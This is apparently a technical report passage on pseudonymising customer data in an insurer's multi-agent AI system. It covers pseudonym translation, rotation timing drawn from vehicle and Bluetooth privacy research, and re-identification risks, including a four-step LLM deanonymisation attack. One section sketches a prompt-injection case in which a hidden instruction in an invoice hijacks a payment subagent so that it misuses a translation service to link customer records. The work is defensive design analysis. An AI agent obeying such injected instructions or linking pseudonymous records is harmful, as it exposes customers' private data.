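In Camenisch and Lehmann's scheme, each database keeps one lasting pseudonym for everything it holds about a person. ScrambleDB instead stores each attribute under a different pseudonym, so a customer's postcode and her diagnosis are separate records with no pseudonym in common. When an analyst needs both, the converter turns the two pseudonyms into one that exists only for that request. The analyst therefore cannot link the results of different requests by comparing pseudonyms. Lehmann proves ScrambleDB secure against parties that follow the rules but try to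 learn what they can, and discusses weaker guarantees against parties that cheat.

Both methods convert exact identifiers. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), which examines methods for the Australian Bureau of Statistics, calls Camenisch and Lehmann's protocol a good starting point for linking ID numbers, but classes it as an exact-matching method. A blind converter could translate a pseudonym such as PERSON_12, but it could not decide whether "S. Huber" is Stefan Huber.

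### What the trusted parties learn

| Trusted party | What it learns | How far the design has come |
|---|---|---|
| Central vault in PEEPLL's basic version | Keyed hashes, pseudonyms and how often each one comes up, but no names | Working implementation for event records |
| Login provider with pairwise identifiers | Who is behind each identifier and when they log in | Standard with several software implementations |
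| Austria's central authority today | Who uses which service, when and how often | In national use since 2004 |
| The same authority after the proposed redesign | Mainly requests to link sectors or identify someone | Security proof and reference implementation |
| Camenisch and Lehmann's converter | The person's identity when it first creates a pseudonym, but not whose pseudonym it converts later | Security proof |
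| ScrambleDB's converter | Which sets of data a request involves, but neither identifiers nor pseudonyms | Security proof |

The insurer's own translation service would look most like Austria's authority. It would hold every table and see every delegated message. In *A Public Comment on NCCoE's White Paper on Privacy-Enhancing Identity Brokers* (2015), Brandão, Christin and Danezis criticise this kind of arrangement. They were commenting on US plans for a broker that passes logins from identity providers to websites, and asked for a rule preventing the broker from being able to tell whether two transactions involve the same user.

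For an insurer, this rule makes sense if another company runs the translation service. If the insurer runs it, blind conversion adds little, because the pseudonymising layer already reads Maria's name in the original documents. A table in a well-protected component is then simpler and easier to check. The insurer could still divide the work among several servers, as in PEP, a publicly documented pseudonymisation system. PEP gives separate servers their own secret key factors, so a thief has to break into more than one.

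Blindness also makes auditing harder. According to an abstract on IBM Research's page *Anonymous credentials on a standard Java card*, Camenisch and Lehmann's original scheme did not let people ask the converter where their data had gone, and a later scheme set out to solve this. Brandão and colleagues want designers to plan for audits and targeted investigations from the start.

### What translation cannot hide

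Suppose one model provider hosts all of the insurer's agents. At 10:41:06, the main agent produces the sentence "Read the garage's estimate for PERSON_7, a Golf damaged in Freiburg on 12 June." One second later, the document subagent receives the same sentence with PERSON_12 in place of PERSON_7. The provider can conclude that both pseudonyms refer to the same person without attacking the translation service.

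The insurer can make this harder by shortening the delegated text to an instruction such as "Report the total of the attached estimate", which needs no pseudonym, town or date. But the provider would still see a request leave one agent and arrive at another a second later. If many claims were running at once, there would be several possible matches, but a single claim at night would have only one. Separate sets of pseudonyms therefore help mainly when observers who each see only one subagent compare their records, as two hosting companies might.

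*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies chains of two to five agents that communicate only through the text each one passes on, and predicts that leaks will accumulate as the chain grows. In the study's longer chains, one agent rewrites the text to remove sensitive information. That could help against an observer further down the chain, but a provider that hosts the rewriting agent reads the text both before and after the rewrite.

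*Illusion* (2026) adds fake messages between agents to hide which of them actually communicate. The fake messages imitate the sender's style and should leave the final result unchanged. They could make guesses based on timing less reliable, but each one requires extra model computation, and they don't change the sentences that the real messages share.

A subagent could also misuse the translation service. Suppose an attacker has a copy of the document subagent's notes on 20 people and takes control of the payment subagent through a hidden instruction in an invoice. If the payment subagent may request any translation, it can submit all 20 pseudonyms from the notes and receive the payment subagent's pseudonym for each person. The attacker can then join the notes to the payments without seeing a name or a mapping table.

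Galindo and Verheul's *Pseudonymized Data Sharing* defines unlinkability as being unable to tell whether pseudonyms held by two different researchers stand for the same person. Unlimited translation removes this protection. Replacing the translations with yes-or-no answers would only slow the attacker down, because matching 20 people to 20 pseudonyms takes at most 190 queries, which a program could send within seconds.

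The safest rule is to give agents no translation tool. The service translates pseudonyms only in messages that the system delivers, and only into the recipient's pseudonyms. It should also reject any pseudonym that it did not issue to the sender for the current task. Otherwise the payment subagent could paste the stolen pseudonyms into a message to the main agent and wait for a translated reply. Limiting the number of people per task and logging translations would help catch misuse that gets past these checks.

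A blind converter cannot apply the whole rule, because the pseudonyms it converts are hidden from it. It can still limit who makes requests, how many they make, and which sets of pseudonyms they convert between. An insurer that worries more about hijacked subagents than about its own converter should prefer one that can read the pseudonyms it converts.

### Notes that outlast a session

In September, the agent saves a note that Maria's physiotherapy bill of 312.40 euros is awaiting reimbursement. In November, she has a new session pseudonym, PERSON_c25a. What the agent can do with the note depends on how the system recorded her.

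| How the note refers to Maria | What the agent reads in November | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September's random pseudonym | "PERSON_90d3 is owed 312.40 euros" | A dead reference, because nobody in the session has that pseudonym |
| A counter that restarts each session | "PERSON_1 is owed 312.40 euros" | The money may go to whoever is PERSON_1 now |
| A permanent pseudonym | "PERSON_7 is owed 312.40 euros" | Correct, but the pseudonym links all her sessions |
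| A protected internal reference | "PERSON_c25a is owed 312.40 euros" | Correct, and the pseudonym does not link the sessions |

A dead reference is less dangerous than a reused number. With a dead reference, the agent overlooks the reimbursement, or tries to pay PERSON_90d3 and gets an error. If PERSON_1 has been reused, the agent can pay the wrong person without getting an error, because the pseudonym now refers to another customer with a valid account.

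*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes the same kind of silent failure with tool names. One agent registers a tool called normalize_data and sets it to write dates as year, month and day. Another agent later calls the tool by that name but expects a different format, so it gets wrong dates. The ordinary log shows only a successful call. Wang's experiments are not about people, but they illustrate the risk of any name that keeps working after its meaning has changed.

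A developer might repair a dead reference by adding a line such as "PERSON_90d3 is now PERSON_c25a" to the November session. The agent would then understand the note, but the model provider and anyone who reads the log could also link the two pseudonyms, so the insurer would gain nothing from having changed them.

With protected internal references, the layer does the conversion outside the model's view:

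1. When the agent saves a note, the layer replaces PERSON_90d3 with an internal reference to Maria.
2. In November, the layer recognises Maria from her customer record and looks for notes with her reference.
3. It replaces the reference with PERSON_c25a and gives the note to the agent.

The reference should not be Maria's customer number, because anyone with a customer list could look that up. Even a random reference would act as a permanent pseudonym for her, because the operator of the memory store would see it in every note about her. The layer can avoid this by encrypting the reference with a new random value each time, so that each note contains a different string. The store then can't find all of Maria's notes by searching for one string, so the layer has to keep its own protected list of which notes belong to her.

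This list, or the key to the references, must be kept after a session ends. *Veil-Then-Reveal* discards everything at that point, so it would need changes to support such notes. In return, the insurer can rotate Maria's pseudonym as often as it likes without rewriting old notes.

In most sessions, the layer should also open and return only notes about the people already involved. Otherwise, a search for "unpaid bills" might bring up notes about Maria and 49 other customers. The layer would then have to create 49 new pseudonyms in her session, and everything the agent wrote about her would appear alongside information about 49 strangers.

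### When the note itself links the sessions

The model provider can recognise old notes even when their pseudonyms are new. In September, its model wrote, "PERSON_90d3 sent a physiotherapy bill for 312.40 euros, reimbursement outstanding." If the layer changes only the pseudonym, the provider receives the same sentence in November with PERSON_c25a in place of PERSON_90d3. A simple text search would link the two sessions and therefore the two pseudonyms.

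Rewording the note would defeat that simple search, but the amount would remain in the note. The insurer could instead store the facts in separate fields and give the agent only "one reimbursement outstanding". The software that makes the payment would insert the amount and the account number later. This is enough for the planner, which needs to know that a payment is due but not how much it is.

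Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built and tested an agent that handles its stored results in much this way. They wanted to stop malicious text in one request from affecting a later one. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The invoice may contain a hidden instruction or an attacker's account number, so the planner should never read it.

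SPA stores each result under a new reference, with separate entries for the value, a security label, and a description of what the value is. The planner sees only the description. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, including a step to retrieve the stored value by its reference. Another program then carries out the plan, and the planner doesn't see the results.

Girrens and Wang tested this on AgentDojo-MQ, their extension of the AgentDojo benchmark to several connected requests. When a later request needed an earlier result that was available, SPA retrieved it in 95.4% of cases, or 89.9% with its strict information-flow rules switched on. So a planner can usually choose the right stored result from a description alone.

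The strict rules also reduced the share of tasks that SPA completed when there was no attack from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because they blocked plans that used untrusted tool results in important actions. This loss comes from SPA's defence against manipulation, so an insurer that only wanted to hide stored values from the planner might avoid it.

SPA's references stand for results rather than people, so it is not a pseudonym system. Two results about Maria have unrelated references, which don't show the planner that both concern the same customer. The planner also receives records of earlier requests and writes some of the descriptions itself. If the September request mentioned Maria Keller or PERSON_90d3, that name could reappear in November through these records. An insurer that adopted the design would also have to translate the pseudonyms in the descriptions and request records. Girrens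 and Wang did not test SPA with pseudonym translation, so their reuse figures do not measure how well an agent would keep track of people whose pseudonyms change between sessions.

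## Deciding when to change a pseudonym

A new pseudonym protects Maria only if an observer can't link it to her old one, and the timing of the change often reveals the link. If PERSON_4be1 disappears from the log at 10:41 and PERSON_90d3 first appears at 10:42, with no other customer active, anyone reading the log can tell that they are the same person. Engineers encountered this problem long before they built AI agents. They have measured it in connected cars and Bluetooth devices, and have designed anonymous networks to address a related problem.

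### Cars with a new pseudonym every second

Connected cars broadcast their positions up to ten times a second so that nearby vehicles can warn their drivers of a collision. If a car used a fixed identifier, anyone with a receiver could record its whole journey, and a journey that starts at the same house every weekday morning suggests who the driver is. Cars therefore use pseudonyms and change them regularly.

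*Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues, 2010) tested how much this achieves. The study simulated 25 to 250 cars driving for 1,000 seconds through one square kilometre of central Boston, and assumed an eavesdropper who received every message. In the first test, each car used a new pseudonym for every message.

The eavesdropper's software linked the messages by movement instead. It estimated each car's speed from its earlier positions, predicted where the car would be next, and looked for a new message from near that spot. For example, a car that travelled 14 metres east in the last second will probably travel about 14 metres further east in the next. If one new message comes from 13 metres further east and another from a side street 40 metres away, the first almost certainly belongs to the same car. The software compared the possible matches, kept the most probable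 set, and repeated this for the next round of messages.

When cars sent at least one message a second in lighter traffic, the software followed the average car correctly for about 800 of the 1,000 seconds. In denser traffic, this fell to about 700. Nearly all the errors occurred at intersections, where the cars' paths crossed. When cars sent one message a second and kept each pseudonym for at least four seconds, the software followed them for almost the whole simulation, presumably because it had fewer pseudonym changes to link.

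*Pre-standardization study on pseudonym change management* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, says that more frequent changes give a vehicle more privacy, and that changing with every message seems to give the most. The Boston simulation supports this, but the gain is small. Even with a new pseudonym every second, the eavesdropper could follow a car for about 13 minutes of a 17-minute drive. The ETSI study also notes that linking old and new pseudonyms is trivial when only a few vehicles change, and that software can predict a vehicle's path across the change.

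Frequent changes also make driving less safe. A car that receives messages from one vehicle under several pseudonyms treats them as coming from several vehicles. Because of this false split, the car may react to "ghost vehicles", which could cause a crash.

### Mix zones, silent periods and simultaneous changes

An alternative is to change pseudonyms where nobody is watching. *Location Privacy in Pervasive Computing* (Beresford and Stajano, 2003) developed this idea using data from a laboratory in Cambridge, where nearly every researcher wore a small device that the building could usually locate to within 3 centimetres. Beresford and Stajano first showed that long-term pseudonyms gave no protection there. They correctly identified every user by checking which desk each pseudonym was at most of the time and who spent the most time at that desk.

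Their solution was the mix zone, an area where no application receives anyone's location. Everyone who enters takes a new pseudonym, so an application cannot directly match someone leaving the zone to someone who entered it. The anonymity set is everyone who was in the zone during the same period.

Beresford and Stajano tried this on more than 3.4 million position readings from two working weeks. A first-floor hallway was too quiet to be of much use, because the anonymity set would have reached two people only if the system reported positions once every eight minutes. A larger zone, covering the corridors, hallways and stairwell on three floors, reached an average of two with a report every 15 seconds. But people took about 50 seconds to cross the larger zone, and more than half of their movements covered less than 10 metres, so someone who entered on the third floor would probably leave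 on the same floor.

Even when two people change pseudonyms together, they may provide almost no cover for each other. Suppose they enter the hallway from opposite ends, and two people with new pseudonyms then leave at opposite ends. Either both walked straight through or both turned round. An observer's uncertainty, in bits, is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of explanation i. If both explanations were equally likely, the uncertainty would be one bit. In the recorded movements, people turned round so rarely that the observer could be 99.9% sure both had walked straight through, which left only 0.012 bits of uncertainty.

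Mix zones for cars have similar weaknesses. *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2020) states that how well a mix zone resists linking depends heavily on its shape, how cars move through it, how many cars there are and how often they arrive. ETSI describes several proposed methods for changing cars' pseudonyms.

| Method | What the cars do | Main weakness |
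|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Change every five minutes, for example, or every 500 metres | An eavesdropper can easily work out the interval |
| Random interval | Add a random amount to the interval | Software can still predict a car's path |
| Silent period | Stop sending for a while after the change | Other cars temporarily lose sight of them |
| Density rule | Change only when enough other cars are nearby | A car on an empty road keeps its pseudonym |
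| Simultaneous change | Tell nearby cars they are ready, stop sending positions, and change together | It works less well in light traffic |
| Encrypted mix zone | Encrypt messages with a key from a roadside unit | It needs roadside equipment |

Silent periods are the clearest example of how protecting privacy can make a system less safe. The European research project PRESERVE simulated cars that changed pseudonyms every 120 seconds and then sent nothing for 3 to 13 seconds. ETSI reports that this gave decent privacy but drastically reduced safety, because other cars could lose track of a car just as it reached a junction. The project therefore proposed that cars wait until they have left the junction.

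ETSI's standards similarly block a pseudonym change while a car is at risk of a collision. Each block can last at most 255 seconds, but an application could keep renewing it, leaving the car with the same pseudonym indefinitely.

The Car-2-Car Communication Consortium, an industry group, pays more attention to where the changes occur. It aims to divide each trip into at least three unlinkable parts, so that an eavesdropper cannot connect the driver's home with the destination. The first change during the trip comes at a random point between 800 and 1,500 metres from the start. Each later change comes after at least another 800 metres and then a random two to six minutes. An insurer could likewise change pseudonyms between the records that reveal most in combination, such as Maria's hail claim and her physiotherapy bill.

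The Boston simulation was close to a worst case, since few eavesdroppers can hear every car. But in *Connected Vehicles*, an attacker with only two listening stations on a campus tracked with 78% accuracy whether a security guard's vehicle was in the residential or the business area. *Connected Vehicles* still describes pseudonyms as an important line of defence. Escher, Sontowski and colleagues simulated realistic city traffic in Luxembourg under a strategy recommended by a European expert platform, and found it harder to link pseudonyms using simple traffic statistics than earlier work had suggested.

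### Bluetooth identifiers that change at different times

Phones and laptops regularly broadcast short Bluetooth messages to announce their presence. To prevent tracking, many replace the address in these messages with a new random one every few minutes. *Tracking Anonymized Bluetooth Devices* (Becker, Li and Starobinski, 2019) found that other parts of the message can still allow a device to be tracked.

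Computers running Windows 10 changed their address about every 16 minutes, but their messages also contained 23 random-looking bytes that stayed the same for about an hour. Because the address and the bytes changed at different times, a listener could recognise the computer by whichever had stayed the same. The listener had to stay within range but did not need to decrypt anything. In one recording, Becker and colleagues followed a computer through 12 address changes in almost four hours. Their longest track lasted 11.2 hours, and they saw no clear upper limit on how long a computer could be tracked while it stayed switched on.

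Apple devices usually changed all their identifiers together but sometimes failed to, and the longest the method could follow one was 53 minutes. The method didn't work on the two Android phones in the test because they did not broadcast continuously. Becker and colleagues tested only a few of their own devices, and manufacturers may have changed their software since 2019.

An agent system can make the same mistake. Suppose the pseudonymising layer replaces Maria's person pseudonym after one message and her account pseudonym after the next:

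| Message | Person pseudonym | Account pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PERSON_4be1 | ACCOUNT_c705 |
| 2 | PERSON_90d3 | ACCOUNT_c705 |
| 3 | PERSON_90d3 | ACCOUNT_1fa8 |

Messages 1 and 3 share no pseudonym, but a log reader can link them through message 2. As long as each change leaves one identifier in place, the reader can keep linking messages indefinitely.

Counters can link records too. According to *Handoff All Your Privacy (2019)*, predictable sequence numbers can let an adversary track Apple devices even though their addresses change. An agent's log can similarly link a customer's old and new pseudonyms if it numbers their messages consecutively across the change, with message 57 under the old pseudonym and message 58 under the new one.

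Becker and colleagues also found that an accessory could expose a device's permanent address. Microsoft's Surface Pen broadcast its tablet's permanent address whenever the user pressed a button, although the tablet never sent that address itself. In an agent system, a single tool that returns the raw customer number would similarly expose the person behind a pseudonym.

Restarting something doesn't necessarily rotate its identifiers, either. When Becker and colleagues switched Bluetooth off and on in the Windows settings, the computer resumed with the same address and bytes. An insurer should therefore check that ending a session replaces every pseudonym.

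### Intersection attacks and Buddies

An observer can also use the times when a person is active to identify them. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) gives the example of Alice, who blogs under a pseudonym about corruption in her city. She uses an anonymous network, so nobody can trace a post to her directly. But Mallory, who works for the local internet provider, can see which customers were online each time a post appeared. Thousands may have been online for any one post, but since Alice must have been online for all of them, Mallory can rule out every customer who was offline for at least one, until only Alice remains.

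This is called an intersection attack, and it works because the pseudonym links the posts. Suppose a colleague of Maria's can read both the agent's log and the list of logins to the insurer's customer website. Of the 200,000 customers, 40 were logged in around the time of her June session and 40 around the time of her September session. With a permanent pseudonym, the colleague knows that the same person was active both times and can compare the lists. If the other customers log in independently, the expected number who appear on both lists by chance is 39 × 39 / 199,999, or about 0.008, so Maria is almost certainly the only customer on both. With session pseudonyms, the colleague has two lists of 40 but no shared pseudonym to show that the same person should be on both.

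An observer can also learn from silence. Suppose a pseudonym belongs to either user A or user B, and its owner has nothing to post in half of all rounds. If A is online and B is offline for five rounds without a post, the probability that A is the owner falls from 50% to about 3%.

Buddies, the system that Wolinsky and colleagues built, tries to stop a pseudonym's anonymity set from becoming too small. In each round, everyone online sends the same amount of data, most of it blank, so an observer can't see who is posting. Before the system publishes anything, a separate component simulates an intersection attack using only public information. If a post in that round could reduce the anonymity set too far, the component can exclude some or all users from the round, and the system then treats them as offline.

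Buddies doesn't set an expiry date for pseudonyms, but its anonymity protection still limits how long one remains useful. If the possible owners are counted as the users who were online for every post, their number can shrink but never grow. A user who requires at least 20 candidates has to wait for rounds when enough of the remaining ones are online. If every other candidate leaves for good, the system must either let the owner post without anonymity or block the pseudonym forever. A new pseudonym avoids this because any current member could be its owner.

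Posting less often makes a pseudonym last longer. If Alice's blog publishes once a day, everyone who connects that day counts as present. In simulations based on real chat records, Wolinsky and colleagues found that Buddies could preserve useful anonymity sets for both short-lived and long-lived pseudonyms. An insurer could similarly have the agent process non-urgent letters in one daily batch, so that the time of processing doesn't reveal when each customer logged in.

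### Timing rules for agents

None of these studies tested AI agents, so the following rules are inferences from them:

1. Change all of a person's tokens together, including those for accounts, policies and email addresses. Restart any counter that continues across the change.
2. Avoid any overlap between old and new tokens. No message, file or tool call should contain both.
3. Change at the end of a task, unless the task lasts so long that it needs an earlier change.
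4. Change many people's tokens at the same time.

The layer has to pause briefly so that old and new pseudonyms don't overlap. ETSI recommends that cars send nothing while they replace their identifiers, since a message containing both old and new identifiers would link them. An agent should finish its outstanding tool calls before the switch. If the bank confirms Maria's payment after the switch, the layer should match the confirmation to her internally and show the agent only her new pseudonym.

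Waiting until a task ends to change a pseudonym serves the same purpose as blocking a change when a collision threatens. If PERSON_4be1 became PERSON_90d3 between the approval and the transfer, the agent could lose track of the payment or make it twice. But a disputed claim may stay open for two years, and the insurer shouldn't use one pseudonym throughout. It could set a limit of three months, for instance, then pause the task, translate the saved notes and continue under a new pseudonym.

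Tasks end at different times, which makes it hard to change many people's pseudonyms at once. The insurer could retire pseudonyms at 2:00 every night for everyone who has no open task. Customers in the middle of a claim would keep theirs until a night when they have no open task. This avoids the problem with PEEPLL's epochs, which end for everyone at once, even those in the middle of a task.

The layer needs to create a new pseudonym only when the customer next appears. Systems that give every time slot its own pseudonym use far more pseudonyms. In an example from *Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge* (Correia, Correia and Rodrigues, 2023), a person who visits two places in one day would need 72 pseudonyms with 20-minute slots and 288 with five-minute slots.

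Correia and colleagues also describe a risk in blocking someone. If the system publishes a list of that person's pseudonyms, anyone who kept old records can use the list to link those records. If someone takes over Maria's account, the insurer should therefore block her customer number inside the layer instead of circulating a list of her pseudonyms.

### One active customer and 40 similar ones

Suppose Maria is the only customer using the agent at 3:00 in the morning, and her pseudonym changes halfway through the conversation. The log shows only one customer before the change and one after it, so the observer can match them with near certainty. Changing her pseudonym ten times that night would hide her no better than changing it once, and each change would give the agent another chance to lose track of her. The layer might as well wait until her task is finished and other customers' pseudonyms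 are due to change.

Now suppose that 40 customers with similar hail claims use the agent on Monday, all their pseudonyms change overnight, and all 40 customers return on Tuesday. If nothing else distinguishes the customers, an observer has a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of guessing Maria's new pseudonym. An observer who matched the old pseudonyms to the new ones at random would get one right on average.

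This works only if the customers are similar. If only five of the 40 had health claims and Maria was one of them, a guess would be right one time in five. If a feature of her claim made the observer 90% sure which new pseudonym was hers, with the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining 39, the uncertainty by Beresford and Stajano's measure would fall from 5.3 bits to 1.0. That is about the same as for two equally likely people, but a single guess would be right nine times out of ten rather than half the time.

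An unfinished task can also link a person's old and new pseudonyms. If Maria's claim is the only unfinished one and only one customer returns on Tuesday, the observer will assume it is her, no matter how many pseudonyms changed overnight. This is another reason to change pseudonyms when a task ends.

A second change on Tuesday night would separate Tuesday's records from Wednesday's, but it would not make Maria's Monday and Wednesday pseudonyms any harder to link. If the same 40 people return, a blind guess at her Wednesday pseudonym still has a one in 40 chance of being right. ETSI's view that more frequent changes give more privacy is therefore only partly true here. More changes leave fewer records under each pseudonym, but each guess becomes harder only if the group of similar people is larger.

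### Why agents differ from cars

Cars broadcast their positions constantly, so tracking software rarely has to predict more than a second or so ahead. Wiedersheim and colleagues found that the software performed much worse when cars sent a message only every two seconds or less often. Maria's sessions are two or three months apart, a gap that works like a very long silent period and doesn't put anyone in danger. So changing her pseudonym between sessions should reveal much less through timing than changing it during one.

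The insurer is worse off in another respect. Someone who wants to track cars across a city must install receivers throughout it, whereas a model provider that hosts all the insurer's agents already has every message. If the provider stores the messages, it can try new ways of linking them later. The pseudonymising layer resembles a mix zone in that the provider cannot see inside it, but the provider reads everything that comes out. Well-timed pseudonym changes, like separate pseudonyms for subagents, therefore help mainly against observers who see only part of the records.

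A car's safety message contains little besides its position, speed and time, but an agent's message also contains text, which can link two of Maria's sessions no matter how well the insurer times the pseudonym change.

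## Limiting what links records after the pseudonym has changed

Suppose Maria's September session starts weeks after her June session ended and uses new pseudonyms for her, her account and her policy. Both sessions still mention Freiburg, and both mention her Golf, because she drives it to the physiotherapist and claims for the mileage. An observer who notices these shared details has reason to think the two sessions concern the same person.

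Details that appear in both records help an observer link them. Once the records are linked, details that appear in only one also help identify the person, since each rules out more people. A permanent pseudonym already links the records without any repeated details, so every new fact about Maria immediately helps identify her.

### Seven details among a million customers

If a larger insurer has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) customers, identifying one of them takes 20 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose each record about Maria reveals one new detail that one customer in eight shares, which gives three bits. For an insurer with customers all over Germany, living in the state of Baden-Württemberg is roughly such a detail.

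| Records linked | Bits revealed | Customers expected to match by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 131,072 |
| 2 | 6 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 9 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 12 | 256 |
| 5 | 15 | 32 |
| 6 | 18 | 4 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.5 |

After seven details, the chance that nobody else matches is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. An eighth detail would raise it to 94%. This calculation assumes that the details are independent, but real ones often overlap. Someone who lives in Freiburg probably uses a garage there too, so the garage's address adds little. However, many details provide far more than three bits, such as an exact date of birth, which provides about 14.

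If Maria has a different pseudonym in each of the seven records, each record leaves about 131,000 candidates unless an observer can link the records. Linking them reduces the count to the figure in the last row of the table, the same as under a permanent pseudonym.

The best-known example is AOL's 2006 release of about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 users. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but the number stayed the same across three months of searches. Reporters at *The New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold. If AOL had used a new number for every search, the reporters would have had no number connecting the landscaper search to the searches for people called Arnold.

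Movements single people out even more easily. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 result by de Montjoye and colleagues, in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* points out that even correctly removing names and phone numbers doesn't prevent this, because the visited places stay in the data.

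A larger dataset gives people only limited protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates the share of people who would still be unique among 20 million. This share falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending the slope measured near one million people in a straight line gives a minimum. By this method, at least 73% of people would be unique from four points and at least 90% from five. The estimate assumes that people move independently, which ignores couples and colleagues who travel together.

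An insurance agent's records also contain places and times, though less precise ones than phone traces do. A hail claim, a garage appointment, a physiotherapy session and a house move would give an observer four such points.

### The theorem behind ε-unlinkability

PlanTwin, a system by Yu and colleagues, shows a remote planner only coarse descriptions of local files. They prove a limit on how well an observer can link two of its sessions through repeated details. As before, an adversary guesses whether two sessions concern the same object, and ε is the upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between its rates of correct and false yes answers.

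The theorem assumes that every session gives each object a fresh random identifier, so the adversary can compare only the fields that both sessions reveal. Let N be the number of combinations of values these fields can take, and suppose all N are equally likely. Two sessions about the same object always show the same combination, while two sessions about different objects do so with probability 1/N. An adversary that concludes two sessions are about the same object whenever their combinations match is therefore N times as likely to reach that conclusion when the object is the same as when the objects differ. No other rule achieves a higher ratio, so ε = ln N.

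For an insurer, the fields might be eight types of business, five regions and six age bands, which makes 240 combinations. If they are equally likely, ε is ln 240, or about 5.5.

Suppose an observer has Maria's June session and 100 sessions from September, exactly one of which is hers. Her session will match. Of the other 99, an average of 99/240, or 0.41, will match by chance, so the observer can be about 71% confident (1/(1 + 0.41)) that a matching session is Maria's. Among 10,000 September sessions, about 42 would match by chance, and the confidence would be only 2.3%. ε is the same in both cases, so an insurer also needs to know how many similar sessions there are to judge the risk.

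### Rare combinations and related fields

Some of the 240 combinations are more common than others. Suppose that one customer in 20 shares Maria's combination, while one in 10,000 shares the combination of a 90-year-old who insures a sailing boat. Among 10,000 sessions, an observer who finds one that matches Maria's combination can be about 0.2% confident that it is hers, compared with about 50% for the 90-year-old.

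Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and, for uneven distributions, replace ln N with the negative logarithm of the smallest probability. The sailor alone would raise ε from 5.5 to ln 10,000, or 9.2, even though the number of combinations hasn't changed. An insurer that reports only an average would miss him, so it should look at its rarest combinations separately.

Two sessions about the same person can be linked even when they reveal no fields in common, because different fields can be related. If one session mentions a pregnancy and another six months later adds a newborn to a policy, an observer would connect them. Yu and colleagues claim that linking through visible attributes is impossible when sessions have no fields in common, but their proof does not account for related fields or for the timing of requests, which the planner can observe.

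### PlanTwin's re-identification test

Yu and colleagues also tested how easily an attacker can recognise an object from its coarse description. Given the description of one file, the attacker tried to pick that file from a pool of candidates by choosing the one that matched on the most fields.

| Fields compared | Correct among 15 candidates | Correct among 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 6.6% | 4.3% |
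| File type | 33.5% | 19.7% |
| File type and role, such as "payment service" | 78.6% | 63.3% |
| All fields | 94.1% | Over 88% |

None of these fields contains a name, a path or any text from the file. Together they still identified most files, and doubling the pool made little difference.

The files came from a library of templates for software projects, so the percentages don't apply to insurance customers. The test also measures only identification. The attacker never had to decide whether the same file appeared in two sessions, so only the theorem supports PlanTwin's unlinkability claim.

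Yu and colleagues use the 94.1% figure to argue for a disclosure budget, a limit on how much the planner may learn about each object. But they measured that figure with all the fields visible and didn't repeat the test with the budget switched on, so the result shows that the system needs some limit, but not how much this one helps.

### Recovering a value after its removal

Free text reveals more than a fixed set of fields. Ma and colleagues tested whether a language model could work out values that their pseudonymising layer had removed. Each of the 1,237 questions was a sensitive fact about a case with its most sensitive value blanked out. The model saw the protected text and four possible answers of the same kind, such as four names or four amounts, so a guess would be right 25% of the time.

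| Protection | Value still readable in the text | Correct answers when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Typed placeholders, Presidio detector | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Typed placeholders, learned detector | 15.2% | 64.0% |
| Dummy values | 44.5% | 59.7% |

The learned detector left a third as many values readable as Presidio did, but the attacker recovered removed values about as often with either detector, because it could infer them from the surrounding text. A larger attacker did no better, and against dummy values a 70-billion-parameter model did worse, with 48.5% correct, because it tended to treat the false values as real.

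These rates would be lower without a list of answers. In a separate check on 102 items, a human reader without such a list judged that 24% to 53% of the facts could still be inferred from protected text, depending on the method.

This test measures how well an attacker can recover values, so it doesn't show whether an observer could link two of Maria's sessions. Another of Ma and colleagues' tests comes closer. The attacker read a text and four sensitive facts, and had to choose the one fact that was about the same case as the text. It succeeded in 99% of questions with the original texts and 93% to 98% with the protected ones. Ma and colleagues explain that the attacker could succeed just by recognising the case, because the protected texts still included the tools, the institutions and the course of events. Finding Maria's September session among thousands would be far harder than picking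 one case out of four, but an observer would have much the same clues.

### Language models that link pseudonymous accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested linkage directly, using accounts on public websites. In their most relevant experiment, they split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile, with a one-year gap between them, and mixed the later profiles with those of 5,000 other people. The attacker had to find each user's later profile among the 10,000 without using usernames.

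The attack has four steps:

1. A language model discards generic comments and summarises the rest as a list of details about the person.
2. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 15 later profiles closest to each earlier one.
3. A model reads the 15 summaries and picks the best match.
4. Another model compares the proposed matches two at a time and ranks them from most to least plausible, so that the attacker can keep only the safest.

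When the attacker limited its matches so that 99% were correct, it still found a third of the users. A version of an older statistical attack, which compared the communities each person had posted in, found almost nobody. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that their method would still find about 35% of users among a million profiles if one match in ten could be wrong, although they call this a coarse estimate.

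Users were much easier to link when more details recurred in both sets of records. In another experiment, the attack tried to match 9,781 users across separate film communities using only the films each person had discussed. With one match in ten allowed to be wrong, it found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

An insurer can't apply these rates directly. The Reddit profiles drew on hundreds of comments about people's lives and interests, while one of Maria's sessions contains four messages about a claim. Lermen and colleagues also warn that two halves of one account are more alike than two separate accounts would be, so their success rates may be too high. But insurance messages contain many exact amounts, dates and car models, which few Reddit comments do.

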